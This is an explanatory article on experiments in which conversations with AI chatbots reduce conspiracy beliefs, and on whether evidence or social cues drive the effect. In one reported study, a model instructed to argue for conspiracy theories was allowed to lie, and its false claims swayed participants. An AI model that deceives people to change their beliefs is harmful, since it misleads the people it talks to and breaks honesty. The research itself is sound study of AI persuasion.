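# How researchers separate argument from social influence when conversations with AI change beliefs

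## The effect to be explained and the rival explanations

Short conversations with AI chatbots change what people say they believe. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, list studies in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, changed support for presidential candidates and addressed scepticism about climate change and vaccines. Researchers disagree about why. Some of the influence may come from rational argument, in which a person takes in evidence or reasoning that bears on whether the belief is true. Some may come from social cues, which are features of the speaker or the exchange, such as warmth, politeness or apparent expertise, that can sway a person independently of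 the argument's content. A live conversation delivers both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### One participant's path

The standard procedure dates from 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether good enough evidence could change the minds of people who already believed a conspiracy theory (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*).

A participant in that study might be an American adult who takes paid surveys online and thinks NASA staged the moon landings. The researchers ask her to describe, in her own words, a conspiracy theory she finds credible, and she writes about Apollo. They then ask what evidence or events led her to believe it, and she mentions that the flag seemed to wave where there is no air. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, condenses her two answers into a single sentence, something like "NASA staged the Apollo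 landings, as the waving flag shows." She rates her confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). She might choose 80. If she chose a number below 50, the researchers would leave her out of the analysis, since they wanted believers.

The researchers randomly assign six in ten participants to discuss their theory with the model. The rest have a control dialogue with the same AI on an unrelated topic (firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs), which shows how much ratings move without the treatment. Our believer in a moon-landing hoax is in the first group. She knows that she is talking to an AI. The researchers have given the model her theory, her reasons and her rating of 80, and have instructed it to "very effectively persuade" her to give the theory up. The model's replies are not scripted. *Just the Facts* (Costello,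 Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a later study with the same procedure, gives examples of what a model tells people like her: a rod along the top edge held the flag out, and a hoax would have needed thousands of people to keep quiet for half a century. After three rounds, which take 8.4 minutes on average, she rates the same sentence again. Belief change is the difference between her two ratings.

Across two experiments with 2,190 believers, the treatment reduced belief by about 20%, and the reduction remained two months later. Ratings fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. The control group's ratings fell by 1% and 3%, respectively. In the first experiment, more than a quarter of treated participants finished below 50, on the disbelieving side of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls.

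These are large effects for the field. To compare studies, psychologists often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically vary. By this measure, the effects in the two experiments were 1.15 and 0.79. In a meta-analysis that the authors cite, 273 earlier effects averaged 0.16, though much of the earlier work had a different aim, such as building resistance in people who did not yet hold the beliefs in question.

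The sample size has since changed. In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the manuscript and the analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which counts 2,044 believers with complete ratings before and after. The reduction is still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say their findings still stand after they reanalyzed the data. *Science* was still evaluating that reanalysis when it published its notice.

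Later work has repeated the result and tested its possible causes. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the same effect when the AI was presented as a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found it for COVID-19 conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* removed the possible causes one at a time.

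### Four families of explanation

The 2024 paper did not establish what caused the effect, and it acknowledged that every conversation was an "admixture of rational argumentation and social cues". *Just the Facts*, by the same three authors, sorts the possible explanations into four groups: content, source, interaction and measurement.

On a content account, the believer moves because she has met relevant counterevidence. Committed believers often know a good deal about their own theory, more than the friend who tries to argue with them, and no human debunker can be ready for whichever theory comes up. A language model more or less can. Nor does a drop of this size require anything exotic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says:

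odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Someone who is 80% sure of a theory gives it odds of 4 to 1. If she learns something half as likely if her theory is true as if the alternative is, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%, a drop of 13 points that is close to what the experiments found. This is only a check on scale, because people don't treat a survey slider as a strict probability, but it suggests that one decent piece of evidence would be enough to explain a drop of that size.

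The 2024 data weakly support the content explanation. The treatment did not reduce belief in the 1.2% of cases where the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. We would expect this if content changes beliefs, because evidence against a true theory is hard to find. But these cases involve only about two dozen people, and participants who simply deferred to the model would show the same pattern if its replies acknowledged that the theory was true.

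In the source accounts, a participant changes her mind because of what she thinks she is talking to, mainly by deferring to it. She may defer to a machine because it has no party or career to protect. Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that whatever comes from a machine is objective and impartial. The original experiment may have encouraged this assumption, since the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral. Ballot and colleagues add two social reasons why a machine might persuade people who would resist a person. People who feel pushed tend to push back, but they may do so less against a program. Conceding a point to another person can also mean losing face, whereas few people care what a chatbot thinks of them. Knowing that the source is a machine could also make people harder to persuade, because they judge a machine's mistakes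 more harshly than a human's, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that before-and-after experiments miss much of this because they seldom record how participants picture the AI. In the 2024 transcripts, they found people who dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." If some participants defer to the AI and others dismiss it, the two reactions could cancel out, and a comparison of group means would show no source effect even though the source mattered a good deal to individuals.

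Interaction accounts attribute the effect mainly to the conversation itself, which is personal, patient and free of irritation. The participant may develop rapport, the sense of being understood, respected and on good terms with her conversation partner, and become less defensive. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, non-judgmental conversations with voters, relies on something similar, as does motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out the client's own reasons for change. A less flattering version is that long, fluent answers simply wear her down. Tailoring involves both content and interaction, because a reply about her flag is better evidence for her than a general lecture on Apollo, but it also shows her that she was understood.

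The remaining possibility is that people's ratings change but their beliefs do not. Part of the drop could be regression to the mean. The researchers keep only people who rate their theory at 50 or above, and some of them rate it that high because of a slip or a passing mood. Their second ratings will tend to fall even without persuasion, much as pupils picked for one brilliant test tend to do a little worse on the next. The control dialogue accounts for this, because the control group was selected the same way and its ratings barely changed.

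It does not solve every problem. The statement our participant rates includes her own evidence, so after hearing about the rod she might lower her rating only because she no longer accepts "as the waving flag shows", and still believe the landings were staged. Spelling out her reasons just before the first rating may have changed that rating. Some people may also lower their ratings to please a researcher who evidently wants them to change their minds.

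The four families part ways when researchers alter the experiment. The table gives the simplest expectation for each.

| Explanation | The model may not use facts or reasoning | Participants think the AI is a human | One message replaces the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Effect shrinks a lot | Little change | Mostly survives, if the message carries the key evidence |
| Source | Survives, as long as the machine still calls the theory false | Shrinks | Survives |
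| Interaction | Survives, as long as the exchange stays warm and responsive | Little change, unless the ease of talking to a machine is what matters | Shrinks |
| Measurement | Survives, unless it came from conceding a detail | Little change | Little change |

Removing the facts is the most informative of the three changes because only the content explanation clearly predicts a large drop in the effect. Costello and colleagues found such a drop in *Just the Facts*. Results from a single message are harder to interpret. A single message removes the back-and-forth, but it keeps the tailoring if the researchers write it around the participant's own reasons. It also usually contains fewer facts than a full dialogue, so either the content or the interaction explanation could account for a somewhat smaller effect. The explanations can also be true together, with each accounting for any share of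 the effect.

### Necessary, sufficient, or just helpful

These comparisons would mean little without random assignment, in which chance decides who gets which version. If gardeners choose whether to buy a fertiliser, the keen ones will buy it, and their tomatoes would have done better anyway. If a coin toss decides which gardens get the fertiliser, keen gardeners are spread across both groups, so a clear difference in tomatoes is probably due to the fertiliser. Random assignment in the debunking experiments likewise spreads stubborn and open-minded people across the groups.

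An ablation removes one ingredient of a treatment and checks whether the effect shrinks. Bread made without yeast stays flat, while bread made without salt still rises, so yeast is necessary for the rise and salt is not. Yeast is not sufficient, because it does nothing without the dough. A warm kitchen helps the dough rise faster but is not necessary, since dough also rises in a cool one. Evidence would be necessary for belief change if the effect collapsed without it, and sufficient if it changed beliefs without any friendliness or attempt to persuade. In practice, evidence in a chat window always comes from some source and in some tone, so any finding of sufficiency holds for a particular setting.

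Ablations that remove one ingredient at a time can miss the contribution of ingredients that substitute for each other. For example, the effect might survive the removal of either apparent neutrality or a friendly tone, but shrink if both were removed. Costello and colleagues did not test removals in combination in *Just the Facts*. A small experiment can also miss an ingredient that contributes two or three points. When the effect survives an ablation, it is therefore safe to conclude only that a large effect does not need the missing ingredient, which may still contribute to it.

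A mediator is something that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome, while a moderator is a prior characteristic that makes the effect larger or smaller. Suppose a text message from the dentist makes patients more likely to turn up by helping them remember their appointments. Remembering is the mediator. If the text helps forgetful patients more, forgetfulness is a moderator.

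Ballot and colleagues provide an example of mediation analysis. They told some participants that they were chatting with a person and others that they were chatting with an AI, but the same chatbot replied to everyone. The human label raised ratings of the partner's neutrality by 0.68 points (the reverse of what the machine heuristic would suggest), and each extra point of perceived neutrality was associated with a 5.65-point larger fall in belief. Multiplying these figures gives just under 4 points of belief change that appears to be due to the label's effect on perceived neutrality. The evidence that the label affected perceived neutrality is strong because participants were randomly assigned to a label. The evidence that perceived neutrality affected belief is weaker because it was not randomly assigned, and people whom the conversation had persuaded may have rated their partner as more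 neutral for that reason.

Trust in AI is the obvious candidate for a moderator. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their trust before the conversation. The effect was about 2 points larger for each step up the seven-point trust scale. People one standard deviation below average in trust still moved 10.7 points further than controls. Trust seems to add to the effect, but a large effect doesn't seem to require it. Trusting people presumably differ from distrustful ones in other ways too, so even the 2-point difference may not be due to trust itself.

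### Why the answer matters

Influential theories hold that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs, such as the wish for control, certainty or a sense of being special, or that loyalty to a group leads people to screen out evidence against their beliefs. If those theories are right, facts should do little to change such beliefs. If the content of the chatbot's arguments explains the 2024 result, the theories would be overstated, and many believers would never have heard a good, specific answer to their own reasons. A human with the same evidence might then do about as well. If the chatbot's warmth or deference explains the result, the older theories need almost no revision, because the chatbot only gets round the defences they describe.

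The answer also bears on whether this kind of influence respects a person's judgement. Someone given an argument can check it, for example by looking up the rod in the flag and judging how well it supports the claim. Someone who simply defers has nothing to check and would accept a false claim as easily as a true one.

A person can weigh reasons in good faith, though, and still end up further from the truth if the reasons are invented. The model's claims in the 2024 conversations were largely accurate. A professional fact-checker hired by Costello and colleagues examined 128 of them and rated 127 true and one misleading. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The model moved beliefs substantially in whichever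 direction it argued. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. When the researchers told the model to provide only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, so much of its earlier effect had probably come from false claims.

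## Deciding what counts as argument and what counts as a social cue

If the chatbot tells the participant who doubts the moon landings that a rod held out the flag, that is plainly an argument. If it adds that geologists in several countries have examined the Apollo rocks and agree that they came from the moon, that is also evidence, but she has to trust the geologists and the chatbot's account of what they concluded. A list of ten dates and measurements could inform her or merely impress her. Even "You're right, the flag does look odd" is polite and also shows that the chatbot has identified which detail needs explaining.

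Researchers have to decide before an experiment which of these features count as argument and which count as social cues. Suppose they tell a chatbot to avoid facts, but it still mentions that historians reject the hoax theory, and belief falls a little. Someone who favours the content explanation can call the historians' verdict evidence, while someone who favours the source explanation can call it an appeal to authority, and both will say the result supports them. A rule fixed in advance would settle the matter, but writing one requires a theory of how arguments and cues work, and psychologists have disagreed about that for decades.

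### Careful thought and shortcuts

Researchers usually start from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It still frames research on AI, including *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). "Elaboration" means thinking about a message by checking its claims, connecting them with what one already knows, and coming up with objections. People do more of it when they care about the topic and have the time and attention. Their attitudes then follow from their own thoughts about the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. When people are bored or distracted, they rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise or likeability. This is called the peripheral route. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most persuasion involves some of each.

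According to Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, attitudes that rest on careful thought last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and predict behaviour better. On this theory, the fact that the 2024 debunking effect was still present after two months suggests, but only indirectly, that participants thought about what they read.

Researchers can't directly observe how much someone thinks about a message, so they test it indirectly. They give some people a version with strong arguments and others a version with weak ones. Readers who attend to the content should find the strong version much more persuasive, while readers who skim should respond to both about equally. The difference in persuasion between the versions therefore indicates how much people thought about the content, and researchers can test what changes it. Distraction reduces the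 difference by making strong messages less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, because distracted readers miss both the merits of strong arguments and the flaws of weak ones.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, applied the test to magazine advertisements that gave strong or weak arguments for a product and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. Argument quality had more effect on undergraduates who had a reason to care about the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who did not. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects by Carpenter, which broadly confirmed the theory's central prediction.

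One weakness of the test is how it defines a strong argument. Researchers usually test arguments on a separate group and label as strong the ones that prompt mostly favourable thoughts. "Strong" then means something like "persuasive to people who are paying attention" rather than logically good. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, also found that the usual materials confound an argument's strength (roughly, how likely a claimed consequence seems) with its valence (roughly, how desirable that consequence would be). *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) takes up the alternative of judging Petty and Cacioppo's arguments by independent standards, with critical questions for each type of argument. Without such standards, a wide gap between the effects of strong and weak messages shows that people attended to the content, but not that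 they reasoned well about it.

### One feature, several roles

In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the same feature can have different effects depending on how much the listener is thinking, so features can't be permanently sorted into arguments and cues. The best-studied example is a speaker's expertise. To someone who is barely paying attention, it is a cue. At moderate levels of thought, it can affect how closely people read. Priester and Petty found that readers examine a message more carefully when they doubt the source's trustworthiness. When people are already thinking hard, expertise can bias how they interpret ambiguous arguments. A feature of the speaker can also be evidence, as when an attractive person advertises a beauty product and her appearance is part of the evidence that it works.

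A source's expertise can also affect people's confidence in thoughts they have already had. Petty and Briñol describe experiments in which participants read strong or weak arguments for a new painkiller, then learned that the writer was either a federal agency or a 14-year-old doing a class report. Learning that the agency had written the arguments made people like the painkiller more when the arguments were strong but less when they were weak, because people who took the information to be accurate trusted their own objections to it more. The result for weak arguments shows that expertise doesn't work only by making a message more persuasive.

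Information about the source affected confidence in this way only when it came after the message. When it came before, it influenced which thoughts people had. Telling participants at the start that they are talking to an AI is therefore a different experiment from telling them at the end, even though both vary who the speaker seems to be. Other features change roles in similar ways. For example, inattentive readers may simply count the arguments rather than evaluate them. A list that classifies "expertise" as a social cue and "facts" as argument will therefore be wrong for some listeners some of the time.

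### The case for a single route

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski thinks that Petty and Cacioppo's distinction between arguments and cues isn't a real one. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) proposes a "unimodel" in which both are evidence and people use them in the same way. In its example, Dr Smith, a noted environmental specialist, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be illegal, and combines this with Smith's claim about freon. Another has no view about ozone but believes that experts are right, and combines this with the fact that Smith is an expert. Both listeners reach the same conclusion by applying a general rule to a particular fact.

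Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, presents the unimodel as keeping the quantitative side of the older theories but dropping the idea that there are two kinds of persuasion. People can still think more or less, and motivation still matters. Kruglanski and Thompson compare arguments and cues to tablets and caplets of the same painkiller. A given tablet may contain a larger dose than a given caplet, but at equal doses the form makes no difference.

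They then argued that the classic experiments had not made the cues and the arguments equally easy to take in. In 13 prominent studies, the cue always seemed easier. It was often a short statement about the speaker, while the arguments filled several paragraphs or a five-minute recording. The cue came before the arguments in nine of the studies and alongside them in the other four. Involved participants may have responded more to the arguments simply because only they had the patience to get through them.

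Kruglanski and Thompson tested this by using a long cue. Students at the University of Maryland read a full-page résumé that presented a Mr Whittaker as an expert either in university curricula or in physical education for young children. They then read his letter arguing for compulsory final exams. His expertise mattered most to students who thought their own university might adopt the exams. Their average support was 0.22 when the curriculum expert wrote the letter and −0.95 when the physical education expert did, on a scale from −4 to 4. Expertise made no reliable difference among students who thought the exams were for other universities, although it should have mattered most to them if it were a shortcut for people who don't care. In a second experiment, all the students had a stake in the exams, and the curriculum expert's advantage disappeared among the half who had to keep a nine-digit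 number in mind while reading. In a third, distraction interfered with the effect of expertise when the résumé filled a page but not when it was two sentences long.

These experiments were small, with a little over 100 students each. Defenders of the two-route theory can reply that a page-long résumé gives people something to think about, and that Petty and Cacioppo always allowed that careful thinkers could treat expertise as evidence. But the theory can then accommodate almost any result, and Simply Psychology lists this flexibility among the main criticisms of it. Whichever theory is right, length can still confound the comparison. In an AI dialogue, the label "AI" takes a second to read, while the arguments may run to hundreds of words. If changing the arguments moves belief more than changing the label, some of that difference could be due to the amount of material rather than its type.

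### When trusting the speaker is reasonable

If people treat a speaker's reliability as evidence, they may be right to. Almost everything anyone knows about the moon landings comes from what other people have said or written, and someone who refused to believe anything on another person's word would know very little.

Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony and disagree about what justifies relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts two positions. Reductionists think the justification has to come from perception, memory and inference, as when someone has often checked a neighbour's weather predictions and found them correct. Anti-reductionists think testimony can justify a belief in its own right. A reductionist would ask whether our participant has any experience of chatbots getting things right. An anti-reductionist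 might say she is justified in believing the chatbot unless she has reason to doubt it, but philosophers developed that view with human speakers in mind, and extending it to a language model takes a further argument.

Bayesian models make the role of trust more exact. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, start from an ordinary observation: advice about medical treatment should carry more weight from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. Their model, which resembles one by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, includes the possibility that the speaker is unreliable. The probability of hearing a report if the belief is true becomes an average over the two kinds of speaker:

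P(report if true) = P(report if true, from a reliable speaker) × P(reliable) + P(report if true, from an unreliable speaker) × P(unreliable)

The same calculation gives the probability of hearing the report if the belief is false. Dividing the probability of hearing it if the belief is true by this number gives the factor by which the listener should multiply their odds that the belief is true.

In an invented example, a woman is 80% sure of a theory, so her odds are 4 to 1. A chatbot reports evidence that would be 20% likely if the theory were true and 80% likely if it were false, or four times as likely if the theory were false. If she trusts the chatbot completely, her odds fall to 1 to 1 and her belief falls to 50%.

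Her brother holds the same theory with the same confidence. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is truthful, and that otherwise it would say the same thing regardless of the facts. For him the sums are:

- if the theory is true: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6
- if the theory is false: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

For him, the report is only 1.5 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, so his odds fall from 4 to about 2.7 and his belief from 0.8 to about 0.73. The same sentence moved her belief by 30 points and his by 7, and both followed Bayes' rule exactly. A larger effect among people who trust AI, which *Just the Facts* found, therefore does not by itself show irrational deference.

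The 0.73 depends on what the brother thinks an untruthful chatbot would do. If he thought it would toss a coin to decide whether to make the report, his belief would fall to 0.68. His distrust also limits how far any report from the chatbot could lower his belief. Even if the chatbot reported something impossible under his theory and certain otherwise, his belief would fall only to 0.67, because the chatbot might be making it up. Hahn and colleagues show more generally that increasingly strong evidence pushes belief towards certainty when the speaker is fully reliable, but that belief levels off short of certainty when the speaker is only partly reliable.

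In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a listener should revise her trust in the speaker together with her belief in the claim. The brother is fairly sure of his theory, so he thinks a truthful chatbot would be unlikely to make this report. Hearing it should therefore lower his estimate of the probability that the chatbot is truthful from 50% to about 24%. A trust rating taken after a conversation partly reflects what the chatbot said, which is a reason to measure trust beforehand.

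People seem to combine source and content roughly as the model requires. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced someone should be of claims such as a drug's safety. Either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, and the news came from either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Strong evidence from a reliable source earned especially high ratings, higher than adding the two separate effects would predict. In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink works, before and after reading a message from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. When the message consisted mainly of endorsements from athletes, belief rose much more if it came from the watchdog. The source made no clear difference when the message gave test results or described the drink's tingly bubbles. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with Bayes'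 rule, which can predict either a larger or a smaller effect of evidence from a better source, depending on how convincing the source and content are together. This is a rough test, because each condition had only 20 students and the rating scale was too coarse to work out what probabilities they had in mind.

The model also takes the starting level of trust as given. Two people could both put their trust in a chatbot at 90% and do the same arithmetic, even if one trusts it because it is usually right and the other because it is charming. To detect irrational deference, researchers would need to examine why people trust the chatbot, or how they respond when the evidence gets worse.

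The example of the sister and brother suggests how the second check could work. If the chatbot gave weaker evidence, with a probability of 0.4 if the theory is true and 0.8 if it is false, the sister's belief would fall to 0.67 instead of 0.50, a difference of 17 points. The brother's would fall to 0.76 instead of 0.73, a difference of 3 points. A listener whose trust is reasonable should therefore be more sensitive to the quality of the evidence than a sceptic is, whereas someone who merely defers would move about as far with either kind of evidence. This assumes that they all read equally carefully, but Priester and Petty's result suggests that doubters read more closely, which would make them more sensitive to the quality of the evidence.

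### Message, process and quality

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three questions as one: what the message contained, what process it set off in the listener, and whether that process was a good one. Researchers can answer only the first from transcripts.

A message's content is easily confused with how people process it, as in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026). The paper compared the persuasion techniques of language models and humans, found more logic and evidence in the models' messages and more emotion and social pressure in the humans', and assigned AI persuasion to the central route and human persuasion to the peripheral one. But in Petty and Cacioppo's theory, these routes describe how listeners process a message, and a reader can skim a logical message or think hard about an emotional one. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026)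 is more careful, noting that the theory concerns the target's processing, while its own experiments concerned the persuader's abilities.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford reads two large studies of political persuasion as good news for human rationality, because evidence and argument seemed to be the crucial ingredient in both. This reading may be right, but confirming it would take evidence about how participants used the facts. Stafford also acknowledges that participants gave the models the benefit of the doubt, and that the models would lose their influence without it.

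The table below shows four ways of reacting to the same sentence about the rod in the flag. The content is the same in all four conversations, so a coder reading the transcripts would give them the same label.

| What the listener does | Process | Is it a good one? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the photograph, sees the rod and lowers her belief | Careful thought about the argument | Yes |
| Skims the reply and lowers her belief because the chatbot has been right about similar things before | Reliance on the speaker | Plausibly, if the record is relevant |
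| Skims the reply and lowers her belief because the chatbot is so pleasant | Reliance on the speaker | No |
| Thinks hard about the rod in order to find a way to dismiss it | Careful but biased thought | No |

The listener in the last row thinks carefully but reasons poorly. Petty and Cacioppo recognised that people can elaborate in a biased way, to protect a view they already hold. The listeners in the second and third rows would both count as taking the peripheral route, but only one of them has a decent reason for changing her mind. For an experiment on AI dialogues, it is therefore safest to define rational argument by what the listener does with the message, and to treat reasonable trust as a separate category so that people who rely on a dependable speaker are not grouped with people who are swayed by a friendly one.

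### Persuasion and manipulation

Whether a process is good for the listener also depends on what the speaker is doing. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them to avoid that scrutiny. Many philosophers draw a similar line, but both definitions have problems.

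According to the account of rational persuasion, a speaker respects the listener's judgement by giving her reasons and letting her decide. The objection is that a speaker can do this and still mislead. A chatbot could offer twenty true facts in favour of a policy and omit the two that count most heavily against it, so the listener can't weigh them. Requiring a balanced presentation would deal with this case, but it would also disqualify most lawyers and campaigners as rational persuaders, because they openly argue for one side.

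Defining manipulation as deception leaves out cases in which nobody says anything false. A man who wants his sister to lend him money might remind her, accurately, of everything he did for her when she was ill, and keep doing so until she feels too guilty to refuse. She has no false beliefs about the loan or his motives, but most people would still say he manipulated her.

Another common account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. This fits the guilty sister better, since guilt can overwhelm her judgement about whether the loan is a good idea. It fits plain lying less well. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues allowed a model to lie in favour of conspiracy theories, a participant could have weighed each invented document and statistic carefully and revised her belief by the right amount given what she had heard. The chatbot would then have misled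 her by supplying false premises, without bypassing her reasoning.

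## Removing the facts: experiments that vary what the AI says

Researchers can instruct a language model to argue from evidence in some conversations and to avoid evidence in others, then randomly assign participants to one version or the other. If belief falls just as far without the facts, something else must be producing the effect.

The fullest test of this kind is Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues. It used the 2024 procedure, again with a version of GPT-4, on 1,290 American believers whose starting confidence averaged 81.8 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned 333 of them to a baseline conversation that closely copied the original, and between 127 and 164 to each of seven variants.

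### Eight versions of one conversation

As in 2024, the model's goal in the baseline was to persuade the participant to give up the theory. The No Facts version kept that goal, but its instructions said the model "MUST NOT use rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or any other strategy based on reasons. The model still had to make clear that it believed the theory was false.

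The Just-the-Facts version dropped the goal of persuasion. The researchers instead asked the model for accurate information about the evidence, including which of the participant's claims were true or false and what that implied for the theory as a whole. In the Concise version, the model still had to persuade, but in replies as short as possible. In the other four variants, the researchers kept the model's instructions the same and changed either what they told participants about the conversation or how they measured belief.

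| Condition | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | |
| No Facts | The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| Concise | The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
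| Overt | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| Abstracted Summary | The sentence participants rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants give their first rating before they set out their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) |

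The last column adjusts for small differences in starting belief, so its values don't exactly equal the difference between the two falls in belief. A minus sign means the variant reduced belief by less than the baseline did.

No Facts is the only variant whose interval excludes zero. Among participants who began above 50, 16.5% in the baseline finished below 50, compared with 5.7% in No Facts. Of the four explanations, only the content explanation clearly predicted a loss this large.

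### What the instructions changed

The result helps decide between the explanations only if the model followed its instructions. A model told to avoid facts may still include some, and a model told to inform may become less friendly without being told to. Costello and colleagues therefore checked the transcripts. They had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasion techniques, which they condensed into five groups. They also used language models to count the factual claims in every message and identify the specific, checkable ones.

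The table gives results for the four conditions in which the AI's instructions differed. The lower five rows show the difference from the baseline in standard deviations (SDs).

| | Baseline | No Facts | Just-the-Facts | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words written by the AI | 1,226 | 829 | 1,340 | 588 |
| Factual claims | 26.5 | 7.2 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| Specific, checkable claims | 12.6 | 0.7 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
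| Factual and reasoned rebuttal | | −1.90 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Citing sources and experts | | −0.77 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Rapport and common ground | | −0.03 | −1.42 | −1.12 |
| Stories, metaphors and examples | | +1.83 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Harms and empathy | | +0.58 | −0.47 | −0.35 |

The No Facts model was as friendly as the baseline model but used stories and feelings instead of rebuttals. It responded to someone's belief that the government was hiding UFOs by talking about children who hear tales of buried treasure. It invited someone who blamed the American government for 9/11 to imagine the grief of the victims' families. The baseline model referred to credible sources in 80% of its first messages, and the No Facts model did so in 2%.

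Just-the-Facts produced nearly the opposite change. The model rebutted the participant's claims about as much as before (the drop of 0.17 SDs could be due to chance), but it did far less to validate the participant or find shared values. The researchers hadn't asked for a colder tone, which seems to have come from dropping the aim of persuading.

### Why these two versions belong together

When the researchers removed the argument and kept the rapport in the No Facts condition, about two thirds of the effect disappeared. But the ban on reasoning might have made the model less persuasive only because any drastic change to its instructions would make it a worse conversation partner. The Just-the-Facts condition was also a drastic change, but it kept the argument and reduced the rapport. Rapport fell by 1.42 SDs, and the researchers detected no loss of persuasion. Belief fell by 11.6 points,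 compared with 10.9 without the change.

Together, the two versions come close to separating argument from rapport directly, which neither could do alone, because each holds roughly constant what the other changes and participants received one or the other at random.

Length can't easily explain the result either. The No Facts model wrote about a third fewer words than the baseline model, which might have made it seem less thorough. But the Concise model wrote even less and still reduced belief by 13.8 points.

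The Concise version also helps with a weakness in Just-the-Facts. A model that doesn't use words to build rapport has more room for evidence, and the Just-the-Facts model made about seven more factual claims per conversation than the baseline model. Those extra facts could have made up for the loss of warmth. In the Concise version, rapport fell by 1.12 SDs and the number of claims fell by a third, yet belief still dropped at least as far as in the baseline, within the precision of the experiment. If warmth matters a great deal, then extra facts must have made up for its loss in one version and brevity in the other, which is possible but requires two coincidences.

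### How large an effect the study could have missed

"No detectable loss" covers a wide range of possibilities. An experiment has 80% power for a difference of a given size if it would detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. As a rule of thumb, that size is

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × standard error

where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one repetition of the experiment to another. For the comparison between Just-the-Facts and the baseline, the standard error was 2.2 points, so the detectable difference was about 6.2 points, or more than half of the whole baseline effect. For the six variants other than No Facts, the figures ran from 5.8 to 6.8 points.

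A component of the conversation that contributed two or three points would therefore probably have gone undetected. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting a two-point contribution from rapport would require nine or ten times as many people in each group.

The interval for Just-the-Facts extends to a belief reduction 3.7 points smaller than the baseline's, so the lost rapport could have accounted for up to about a third of the effect. Costello and colleagues estimate a 95% probability that Just-the-Facts kept at least three quarters of the effect. That probability is only 68% for the Overt version, although every variant except No Facts had at least a 97% chance of keeping at least half.

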